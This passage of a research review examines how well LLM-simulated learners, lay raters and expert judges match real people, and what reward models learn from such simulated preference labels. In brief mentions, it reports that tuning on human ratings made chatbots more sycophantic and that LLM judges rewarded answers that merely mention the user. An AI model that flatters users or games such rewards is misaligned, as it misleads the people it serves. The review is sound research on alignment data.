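Yuan and colleagues propose that developers write down what a simulated learner can use, what causes its errors and how it changes with teaching. They distinguish five levels of detail, from E0, which specifies nothing, to E4, where researchers have fitted the learner's knowledge and its changes to records of real learners. The levels in between specify a fixed list of skills, a list that grows with the curriculum, and explicit misconceptions. Such a description can guide the prompt or an outside program that controls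 the model, without changing the model's own knowledge. Evaluators can also check the simulation against it, for instance by testing whether the pupil makes the borrowing mistake on every problem that needs borrowing and no others. But the simulated pupils that Xu and colleagues studied departed from their explicit profiles. Developers can write a profile without new human data, but they need such data to find out which misconceptions people really have and how common they are.

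Fine-tuning can make a model follow such a description more consistently. Do and colleagues trained models on several thousand examples in which a simulated pupil changed its answer only after targeted feedback. This raised the selective flip score by up to 0.56. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, so the method needs no responses from real pupils, but it therefore teaches the model how the researchers think pupils should respond.

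Unlearning goes further and is meant to remove knowledge from the model. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) applied it to questions about the programming language Python. For each question they wanted the open model Mistral-7B to forget, they trained it toward three plausible wrong answers instead of the correct one, while trying to preserve its performance on other questions. On new questions about the same concepts, the original model got about 85% right. It got about 75% right after forgetting a tenth of the questions on those concepts, and less than half right after forgetting 40% or more.

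The researchers then retrained the model, either on the correct answers or on another model's explanations of its mistakes. Both methods recovered part of what it had lost. This is useful for practising teaching, because the simulated student starts with a real deficit and can improve. But Song and colleagues did not compare the model with human beginners, and the wrong answers they trained it on did not come from beginners' mistakes. They state in their abstract that unlearning produced more novice-like responses than prompting alone, although they also list a comparison with prompting as future work. The method works without human learners, but matching a particular group would require evidence of what its members don't know.

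### Training on real learners' records

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained a small open model on records of real people playing chess, writing English as a foreign language or solving maths problems. They first trained it on the pooled records of 100 or 200 people in each subject to teach it common mistakes. They then made a copy for each of 60 other people and trained it further on that person's records. The table compares these copies with GPT-5.4, which received a description of each person's history in its prompt. For chess and maths, fidelity is the share of moves or answers that matched the real person's. For writing, it is how closely the number and types of errors matched.

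| Subject | Pooled records | Records per person | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| English writing | 7,800 | 73 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Maths | 23,400 | 153 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The gain was large only in chess, where each player had contributed the most data. Even there, a specialized program trained on human games and given only the player's rating reached 0.45. Much of the gain over GPT-5.4 therefore came from learning how people in general play. In maths, the improvement was less than 3 points across 15 students, which could be partly chance.

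Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulated student reached the correct answer after a tutor's guidance. In maths, the trained copies did so 92% of the time and GPT-5.4 71%. This does not show that they learn as the real students would, because the measure compares their answers with the correct answer, not with the real student's next answer. A simulated student who accepted every correction would get a perfect score, even if the real one usually stayed confused. The test with irrelevant feedback by Do and colleagues would help to distinguish simulated students who learn like the real ones from those who accept every correction.

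The researchers then used the simulation of chess players to train an AI tutor. Chess players judged 91% of this tutor's responses to be free of misleading errors, compared with 72% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the first tutor's training also penalized false statements about the board and rewarded a particular teaching style, so its advantage may have little to do with the more faithful simulation.

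### From pupils to adult raters

Models can also make simulated adults too competent. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave 473 British and American adults questions with a tempting wrong answer. One question was what volume of dirt is in a hole that measures 3 feet in each direction. A common answer is 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. The adults were paid participants from Prolific, an online recruitment service for research, so they resemble an AI developer's crowdworkers much more than schoolchildren do.

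Each simulated adult had a persona that included a level of reflection from 0 to 4. They answered four questions from an existing test and four from a new one. No human answers to the new test were public before the models' training data ended. In all four simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every simulated adult got all eight questions right, whatever level of reflection the prompt described. Real people gave the tempting wrong answer 41% of the time on the new test.

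Newer models don't always have this problem. On the existing test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave tempting wrong answers about as often as people did, once the researchers adjusted for people who had already seen the questions. On the new test it did so about a quarter of the time. But the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were spread across individuals differently from those of real people. Between 49% and 82% of the adults these models simulated got full marks on the new test, compared with 8% of real adults. Most of the other simulated adults got none or one right, while most real people got some right and some wrong. The researchers picked these three models because they had made such errors in earlier trials, so other models may do worse.

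The simulated adults described their personalities accurately in questionnaires, but the prompt had just told them what those personalities were. They did worse in two scenarios where they had to choose a restaurant or decide about a medication when medical advice conflicted with claims on social media. The researchers coded the written responses for 15 behaviours, such as which sources the person would consult. Every simulation showed at least eight of these behaviours too often, by 20 percentage points or more. The scenarios had no single correct answer, so too much knowledge can't fully explain these errors.

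Lay raters' preference labels can differ from experts' because of taste as well as knowledge. In Raghunath and colleagues' study, some of the people who preferred the over-prescribing chatbot may not have known that antibiotics can't cure a cold, while others may have liked a chatbot that offered stronger treatment. Making a model forget the medical fact would address only the lack of knowledge. It might not even produce the right preference, because a simulated patient who doesn't know what antibiotics do has no reason to want them. The simulated patient must also mistakenly believe that antibiotics help, or want stronger treatment.

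Teachers and researchers have catalogued many of the mistakes that children make in arithmetic, but a developer simulating lay raters of medical or legal answers would often first have to find out what those raters believe and like. The settings from the pupil studies are also unlikely to carry over. A limit of four remembered facts suits a child who has read a text once, but a rater can usually reread both answers before choosing. Such a limit might still reasonably imitate raters who skim, if a comparison showed that the simulated and real raters miss the same things.

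## Do model-written labels resemble expert or lay judgments?

Developers often ask an LLM judge which of two answers is better without specifying whose opinion they want. The judge's labels may still be closer to those of experts or to those of lay raters, and a developer who trains a model on them would then favour that group by accident. How much this matters depends on how far experts and lay raters disagree.

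Experts and lay people can disagree sharply about creative writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, almost all from graduate writing programmes, and three language models imitate the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 131 lay people compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models had only a prompt, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time, while the lay judges preferred the AI one. The lay judges mostly cited flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

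But the gap changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works. The writers then preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. A simulated writer that always favoured human prose would therefore match the real writers in the first comparison but not in the second.

### Two experts and two crowdworkers per item

The MultiPref dataset (Miranda et al., 2024) is closer to what developers use for training. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison on a five-point scale. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed these ratings to see how much the choice of annotator pool affects the labels.

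Each pool had only two raters, so it had a majority label only when both agreed, and the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label (one answer, the other, or a tie) differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these items, and the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

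Chance could explain much of this. Suppose that 66% of all raters would choose one answer, 17% the other and 17% a tie. Two raters would then disagree about half the time, as the experts did. When two pairs of raters each agreed on a label, the pairs would still give different labels about 21% of the time and choose opposite winners about 10% of the time. These rates are close to Jha's, even though the example assumes no difference between the pools. Real items vary in how clear they are, which would probably lower the rates due to chance. But Jha found a similar rate of opposite winners (8.5% of 246 items) in another dataset, MT-Bench, where the two pools were the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, with no crowdworkers. Testing whether experts disagree with crowdworkers more often than with each other would be a more direct check.

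Jha also ranked the six models by win rate, once using the expert labels and once using the crowd's, and the two rankings were identical. Rankings can match even when experts and the crowd disagree on individual items, because opposite disagreements can cancel out in a win rate, just as errors can in an overall approval rate.

Switching pools still moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, so the verdicts didn't cancel completely. That seldom matters when models are far apart, but two of the six were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. The gaps shrink as more models share the same range of win rates, and Jha puts the chance that switching pools changes at least one position at 28% for six models, 86% for ten and over 99.9% for twenty. These estimates are rough, because the chance of any change among the six can't be lower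 than the 38% for one pair. Still, a stable ranking of six models is weak evidence that a ranking of twenty would be stable, and we can infer little from it about the individual labels that a reward model learns from.

### Judges that lean toward the crowd

Jha then had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. The table's agreement figures cover only the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

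| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference (points) | Verdicts reversed when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, but they didn't match either group well. Where the expert and crowd labels differed, the judges matched the crowd label on 40% to 46% of items, the expert label on 33% or 34%, and neither on the rest.

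The lean toward the crowd is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Jha used all the items, as planned in advance for the main analysis, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were compatible with zero. Small changes in procedure mattered more than the pool did. Changing only the output format changed one judge's answers on more than half of 500 items. A single independent researcher did this work, and other teams would need to repeat it with larger models.

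Nobody yet knows what causes the lean. Jha first thought that noise in the judges' verdicts was hiding a larger effect, but withdrew this explanation after finding that the more consistent judges leaned less. The judges' developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, which Jha could not check. Crowdworkers may also agree with one another more than experts do, which would make their majority easier for any judge to match. Jha did not ask the judges to answer as either group, so the results show only their default tendency, not how well they can simulate someone.

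An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a larger difference in the same direction. GPT-4 chose between two models' answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians made the same choices for diet, ten clinical psychologists for mental health, and ten lay people for each subject. GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time in both subjects, but with dietitians only 64% of the time and psychologists 60%. Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. The experts often objected to inaccurate or potentially harmful advice, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, while GPT-4 tended to overlook such problems and reward detail. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer judges may well catch errors that it missed.

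A model judge can also differ from both experts and lay people in the same way. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), one expert relabelled 120 TikTok items that crowdworkers had labelled as hostile to immigrants or not. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items but with a language model on only 75.8%, though a single expert can't represent the field.

### Judges that come closer to experts

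Other studies have found that models agree with experts more closely than lay raters do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how three experts, three models and crowdworkers rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters answered specific questions, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or encouraged the other person to say more. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

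Kumar and colleagues found that, across 21 questions, the median agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. This comparison favors the model, because they compared its ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one expert's. Crowdworkers agreed less with the same median. The model also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67 across the questions, compared with 0.17 for crowdworkers).

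Part of the model's advantage may come from the worked examples in its prompt. Kumar and colleagues note that crowdworkers who do many short tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. Crowdworkers who had studied the same examples might have come closer to the experts.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. The researchers scored chatbot replies to people who had described their troubles on Reddit, rating how far each reply soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's own account of what happened and who was to blame. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 replies. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the behaviour. The average of about three lay raters agreed with the experts' average at 0.41 to 0.53.

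Lay raters had the most trouble noticing endorsement. Their majority caught 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts' agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40, so their labels are an uncertain standard. The researchers had also used the Qwen judge's scores to ensure the sample included replies with both low and high endorsement, which may have raised that judge's agreement with the experts.

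Both studies show that models can recognize what experts recognize, but not that they share experts' preferences. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study found replies written as a friend and as a therapist about equally helpful, although the friend's replies endorsed more. The experts didn't rate helpfulness, so they might have agreed with the lay raters. A developer could use these model judges to flag endorsement, but would need other evidence before treating their overall preferences as a therapist's.

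### What makes expert labels easier to match

A written rubric seems to help when the text contains most of what a rater needs. For example, a rater can usually tell from a conversation whether one person gave advice. Lin and colleagues tried to match nine experts' scores for business proposals, and likewise conclude that qualities grounded in the proposal are easier to match than those that depend on outside knowledge or values.

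Giving language models the same rubric as experts is not enough to make their ratings match. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate research ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering how novel, feasible and likely to be true each idea was. Three LLM judges used the same rubric and scale, but their ratings never correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35. The judges rated most ideas somewhat above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores widened the spread by only 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 9.

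Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on some of the scientists' ratings. Given two new biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist had rated higher 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. Conference reviewers agreed with one another on 61% of such choices, though they were reviewing papers, not ideas. Scientists' ratings therefore contain patterns that a model can learn from examples but didn't pick up from the rubric. For example, scientists may have preferred ideas that resembled their own work. The study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether the untrained judges were closer to the public.

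LLM judges can also reverse experts' preferences. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts preferred research questions based on human authors' work, while LLM judges preferred questions written by GPT-5.5. The experts often found GPT-5.5's questions narrow, more like small changes to an existing paper than new directions. To notice this, a rater has to know what else the field could be asking, which isn't clear from the question alone.

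Even on questions with agreed answers, models given detailed guidelines match experts very unevenly. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models the full guidelines for five labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine and told them to work as experts in the field. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts' consensus on 86.5% of items in one legal dataset and 47.0% in another. These models are now dated, and the test measures competence more than fidelity because it leaves out the labels individual experts gave before they reached a consensus.

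An LLM judge also looks better when the experts agree with each other. In *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams, three legal experts graded 50 answers, and their grades had an average correlation of 0.70. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out, the combined score of several LLM judges was closer to the average of the other two experts than the left-out expert's grade was. This is a good result for estimating a typical grade, but it doesn't show that the judges grade as an individual expert would, because a combined score naturally lies closer to an average than one person's does.

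When experts hold two different views, LLM judges tend to reproduce only the more common one. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, all using the official grading regulation and a reference answer. One examiner read the regulation differently from the other two on some answers, and none of the 26 models consistently gave that examiner's grades. A panel of three leading models also agreed with each other more than the examiners did (0.77 versus 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the minority examiner was wrong, ignoring that reading makes the models better graders, but they still failed to simulate the panel.

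This also explains how a judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge compared pairs of research reports and matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. The sample was only ten pairs, with five experts for each, but the same thing happened with the economists described earlier. The best models gave the economists' most common answer more often than the economists themselves did.

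A model judge can be close to experts on one quality but not on another. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that a model's scores for the novelty of creative writing predicted both experts' and crowdworkers' preferences, but its scores for whether expressions made sense in context predicted only crowdworkers' preferences. A developer who checks a judge only on novelty could therefore wrongly conclude that its judgments resemble an expert's overall.

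### Does a persona move the labels toward the right group?

Telling a judge model to act as an expert might correct any default lean toward lay raters. When Szymanski and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, its agreement with experts increased.

| Raters | Agreement with GPT-4, no persona | Agreement with GPT-4 as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Lay people, diet questions | 80% | 76% |
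| Clinical psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay people, mental health questions | 80% | 76% |

Each subject had only 25 questions, so one question was worth 4 points. The whole effect could therefore come from GPT-4 changing its choice on one question per subject where experts and lay people disagreed. That would raise its agreement with the experts by 4 points and lower its agreement with lay people by 4. The persona also made some of GPT-4's more specific judgments less like the experts'. When GPT-4 judged which mental health answer was clearer, its agreement with the psychologists fell from 70% to 40%, though this result is also based on only a few questions.

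Bao and colleagues used a more detailed persona, built from each scientist's own ideas. It brought the judges slightly closer to the scientists in most settings. It did not significantly help the judge that could search the literature, and it made that judge's novelty ratings worse when the search results conflicted with the persona on what was new.

Personas of ordinary people have had a similarly small effect. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated a study in which lay people and legally trained people from Harvard and Yale law schools had judged the same case. A company promised a customer that there were no fees but charged $2.99 with every payment, as the fine print allowed. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far the customer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people gave higher ratings than the legally trained respondents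 for both consent and the likelihood of enforcement.

Arbel gave eight models these questions, with and without personas representing a cross-section of the American public. The personas moved the average model about 0.3 points closer to the lay ratings on each question. With personas, five of the eight models were closer to lay people than to the legally trained group, a split that could easily be due to chance. Of the three ratings, all eight models and both groups of people put enforcement highest and fairness lowest, so the ranking can't show which group the models resembled. Arbel did not test a lawyer persona, which would have shown whether the models could produce both sets of ratings.

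A persona can make a model's labels resemble those of the wrong people. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), Sarumi, Welch and colleagues had Llama 2 13B label hate speech and abuse using personas based on the original human annotators. One dataset, of tweets about Brexit, had three annotators who were Muslims or immigrants to Britain and three who were researchers with a Western background. With the persona of a male Muslim migrant, the model produced labels most like those of two of the Western researchers. Eight experts in gender studies had labelled the other dataset for abuse, and six of the eight personas didn't correspond to any real annotator.

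The personas also agreed with one another too much. On the Brexit tweets, agreement was 0.35 among the human annotators and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the individual personas, depending on how much randomness was allowed in the model's output. The model was small and is now old, and the personas differed in background, not expertise. One of the prompts also asked whether a tweet expressed hate "towards Brexit", while the human annotators had looked for hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration, so some of the mismatch may come from the prompt's wording.

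No study appears to have run the most direct test, which is to prompt the same judge as an expert and then as a lay rater, and compare the gap between its two sets of labels with the gap between the real groups. Szymanski and colleagues came closest, but they had no lay persona and too few questions. The passages from Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study would suit this test because writers and lay readers differed widely, and the writers' preference reversed after the models were fine-tuned. A faithful judge prompted as a writer would choose the human-written passages about 83% of the time when the AI passages came from models that had only a prompt, and about 38% of the time when they came from fine-tuned models. Prompted as a lay person, it would choose the AI passages more often in both cases. The researchers would also need to show each pair in both orders, because a judge that reverses a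 quarter or more of its verdicts when the order changes could hide a real gap or produce a false one.

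## What does a reward model learn from simulated preferences?

Most reward models turn preference labels into scores, or rewards, using the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's

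If the rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training finds the rewards that make the labels most probable. Suppose 55 of 100 labels prefer A. The logarithm of their probability is 55 ln p + 45 ln(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for A. This is highest when p is 0.55, so the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20.

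Suppose that experts prefer A 30% of the time and lay people 80%. The table shows what a reward model would learn from four sets of labels. The last column applies the formula given earlier for instruction tuning, assuming that the model starts out giving A and B equally often and that the penalty strength is 0.2.

| Source of the labels | Labels preferring A | Reward difference | How often the trained model gives A |
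|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | −0.85 | 1% |
| Lay people | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9% |
| Collapsed simulation of either group | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| Faithful labels, half from each group | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |

The reward model trained on the collapsed simulation learns a weak preference for A that neither group holds. Further training strengthens this preference, and the final model gives A almost three times as often as B, although experts prefer B.

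A better simulation would not be enough, because aggregation is a separate problem from simulation error. If the developer pools faithful labels from the two groups half and half, the result is still 55%. If every label records its group, the developer can split the faithful labels back into 30% and 80%, but splitting the collapsed labels would give 55% for both groups.

Without that record, it may be impossible to tell from the labels which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose a quarter of the raters are physicians, who choose A only 1% of the time because it could hurt someone, and the rest are lay people, who choose it 70% of the time. A wins 53% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it slightly higher than B. But the average reward difference (A minus B), weighted by group size, is −0.51, so B has the higher average reward. The labels would look the same if everyone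 chose A 53% of the time, but then A would have the higher average reward.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that this problem is general. No method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward when there are two types of rater and no information about who they are. A developer may not want that ranking, since it lets a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones. But ordinary training also affects whose preferences count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that this training amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks options by how often they beat the others.

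### Imitating disagreement with noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early project to simulate annotators for this kind of training, so that training methods could be compared without paying for new human labels each time. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker's did, roughly 65% of the time. But the GPT-4 labels varied too little, so the researchers created 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of their labels at random.

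This variability let the simulation reproduce an important effect of training on human labels. When researchers train a model for too long on rewards learned from those labels, its answers eventually get worse even though their rewards keep rising. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce this decline. The simulation also ranked training methods much as people did, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that the researchers had not trained themselves.

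The noisy labels were much less useful for training a model that people like. In human comparisons with an older OpenAI model, a model trained on human labels won 55% of the time. A model trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels won 50%, and one trained on the noisy labels won 43%, about the same as the 44% before preference training. Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance.

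Random flips imitate the amount of disagreement without reproducing who disagrees about what. Flipping a quarter of the labels turns a 30% preference into 40% and an 80% preference into 65%, which halves the gap between experts and lay people in the example. Dubois and colleagues describe the noise as unbiased because it leaves the underlying preference unchanged. A majority for A stays a majority for A, so the noise can't create a group with a different preference.

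The random flips are also as common on easy questions as on contested ones. Real raters who want antibiotics for a cold may well want them for a sore throat too, and a reward model can learn that pattern, but randomly flipped labels contain no pattern to learn. Real raters also differ in how careless they are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) predicts that attentive users will favour the stronger of two models more often, while casual users may choose at random.

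### PRISM-X: the same experiment with real and simulated users

Simulated users could help a developer choose a training method if they preferred the same trained models as real people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who had rated chatbot answers in 2023 for the PRISM dataset. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B on those ratings in two ways. Pooled tuning treated all 1,500 participants' ratings alike. Personalised tuning also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which the model received along with that person's messages.

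Two years after the first study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned for a blind comparison of four models: the two tuned models, the original model, and a model whose prompt described the participant. Each participant talked to all four about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The table compares both versions with the participants' rankings. As a human ceiling, Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the scores that person had given the models in the same session.

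| | Participants' own scores | GPT-4o reading real conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the models' overall strength among participants | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Same favourite as the participant's ranking | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the participant's full ranking (0 = chance, 1 = identical) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Participants preferred personalised tuning, followed by pooled tuning, the original model and the prompted model. Simulated users who held their own conversations produced the same order. Simulated users who read the real conversations swapped the top two, but this matters little because participants rated personalised tuning only 1.46 points above pooled tuning on a 100-point scale. Participants' final rankings also showed no significant difference between the two. The simulated users therefore got the broad order right, although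 agreement across four models is limited evidence.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. Those who held their own conversations identified a person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random. One reason is that they ranked the first model they were shown best in 44.9% of cases and the last one best in 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so these errors largely cancelled out in the overall results but not in any one person's ranking. The tuned models gave longer answers, which real and simulated users both tended to prefer, so GPT-4o could predict part of the overall order without knowing anything about a particular person.

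Simulated conversations would also give a reward model few examples of the subjects on which people may disagree most. GPT-4o tended to raise general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while only real participants raised some sensitive subjects, such as abortion.

Faithful labels can also have undesirable effects. Tuning on human ratings made the models more sycophantic, and participants rewarded the sycophancy. A reward model trained on a perfect simulation of those participants would learn to reward it too.

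*PRISM-X* tested whether simulated users can compare training methods. Both tuned models learned from human ratings, so the study did not test whether simulated users' labels can replace human ones. It also did not compare experts with lay people. The two groups' preferences may differ more on medical or legal answers than participants' preferences did in the study's everyday conversations.

### Training on imaginary people

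Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, used language models to produce over a million preference labels for imaginary people. They trained a small model on these labels to read a few of a person's choices and adapt its answers to that person, then tested it on real people.

Many of the first personas were too vague. A persona that didn't mention diet might prefer vegan recipes in one label and a steakhouse in another. When a persona didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o chose at random and added a detail to the persona to explain the choice. This reduced the uncertainty of the labels from about that of a 66–34 split to that of a 97–3 split. The added details made the personas consistent, but some of their tastes were random, so there is no reason to expect them to represent a real population.

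Simulated users may not need to match real people individually, as long as their tastes are varied enough to include those of a real person. The model can then use a few of that person's own choices to infer which tastes to follow. In a test with 50 people and 11 questions, participants preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time. The simulation had overstated the benefit, with simulated users preferring the personalised answers 83% of the time.

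The human test also didn't compare the personalised model with one given ordinary preference tuning, which uses no information about the person. Among simulated users, ordinary tuning had already beaten the original model 72% of the time, so much of the 68% may come from general improvement. The small difference between pooled and personalised tuning in *PRISM-X* makes this more plausible. Singh and colleagues also left out questions about values and politics, on which the simulated users might have been less realistic.

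*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) instead learns a set of basic scores that everyone shares and a weight on each score for each person. For example, suppose answer A is 1 point less accurate than B and 1 point more reassuring. If experts give accuracy a weight of 1.50 and reassurance 0.65, A's reward is 0.85 lower than B's. If lay people's weights are 0.40 and 1.79, A's reward is 1.39 higher. The same two scores can therefore produce both groups' preferences from the earlier example.

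The researchers learned the basic scores from simulated annotators, who each had two simple tastes, such as a preference for short answers. They then estimated weights for 28 volunteers from 15 choices each. In 15 further comparisons per person, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (plausible range 57% to 77%). This suggests that researchers can learn the basic scores from simulated labels and the weights from real people's choices, although a taste for short answers is much easier to simulate than a physician's judgment of risk.

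*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports less success with personalisation based on real people's conversations. Three annotators judged 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones, while LLM judges rated the personalised answers higher. Several LLM judges favoured answers that simply mentioned something about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". A reward model trained on their labels could learn to reward such remarks.

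Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on human annotators' ratings also did poorly, correlating with human ratings at only about 0.3. But the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, so the reward models may have predicted the ratings nearly as well as another person could. The annotators were also judging answers meant for other people, who might have rated them differently.

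A simulation can also play the user while a separate judge supplies the rewards. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulated users, with LLM judges scoring the conversations. They then asked 283 people to compare the assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained against a model only prompted to act as a user beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which was no measurable benefit. Training against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages raised the win rate to 58.1%.

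In a separate automated benchmark, adding personas to the prompted simulation helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned one. Using larger models for the prompted simulation made no significant difference, while larger fine-tuned simulations produced better assistants. Human data therefore seems to matter more than the simulating model's general ability. But an imperfect simulation can still be useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that training with simulated users carried over to real participants, even though the participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, a behavior the simulation was not designed to capture.

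### Reward models that represent several groups

Developers can keep experts and lay people apart in several ways, which require different information about the raters.

| Approach | What the reward model learns | What the labels need |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | One reward per answer for each pool | The pool behind each label, and enough labels from each pool |
| A distribution of rewards | A range of rewards for each answer | Labels from varied raters, but no identities |
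| Shared scores with personal weights | A reward for each rater | Rater identities, several labels per rater, and several raters for the same pairs |
| Examples of a rater's choices | A reward that depends on those choices | Rater identities and several labels per rater |

Separate reward models are the simplest solution, but they need the most data. Shenfeld and colleagues report that training a separate model for each person took about 25 times as many labels per person as their own method. This is less of a problem with only two pools, experts and lay people, because all the experts contribute to one model. But that model then averages away disagreement among the experts.

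A distribution of rewards can show that raters disagree about an answer, but not that experts are the ones who dislike it. Anonymous labels don't even fully determine the distribution. If 55% of raters prefer A, they may all be nearly indifferent, or two groups may strongly disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise labels. A ranking helps because it records several choices by the same person.

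Conditioning the reward model on the rater keeps the most information, but few datasets support it. Kirk and colleagues note that most early preference datasets have no stable record of who gave each label. PRISM has one, but its participants did not rate the same answers. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models add labels to it, which brought back the risk of simulation error.

None of these approaches can restore a difference between experts and lay people that the labels lack. If a developer trained separate expert and lay reward models on the collapsed labels, both would learn the same reward difference, 0.20. Training separate models can also do harm if the simulation exaggerates each group's preferences. If simulated experts preferred A 10% of the time and simulated lay people 95%, the two models would learn reward differences of −2.20 and 2.94, which represent much stronger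 preferences than either group has.

### When synthetic labels are good enough

If experts agree or a developer can check the answers, a simulator's competence matters more than its fidelity to real people. For example, a program can test whether code works, so it doesn't matter whether real programmers would have noticed the bug. In Suh and colleagues' automated benchmark, the fine-tuned simulated users produced a better assistant for most kinds of task, but the improvement wasn't significant for mathematics or coding. The *AlpacaFarm* results also favour competence, since the single consistent annotator produced a better model than the more realistic pool of noisy annotators.

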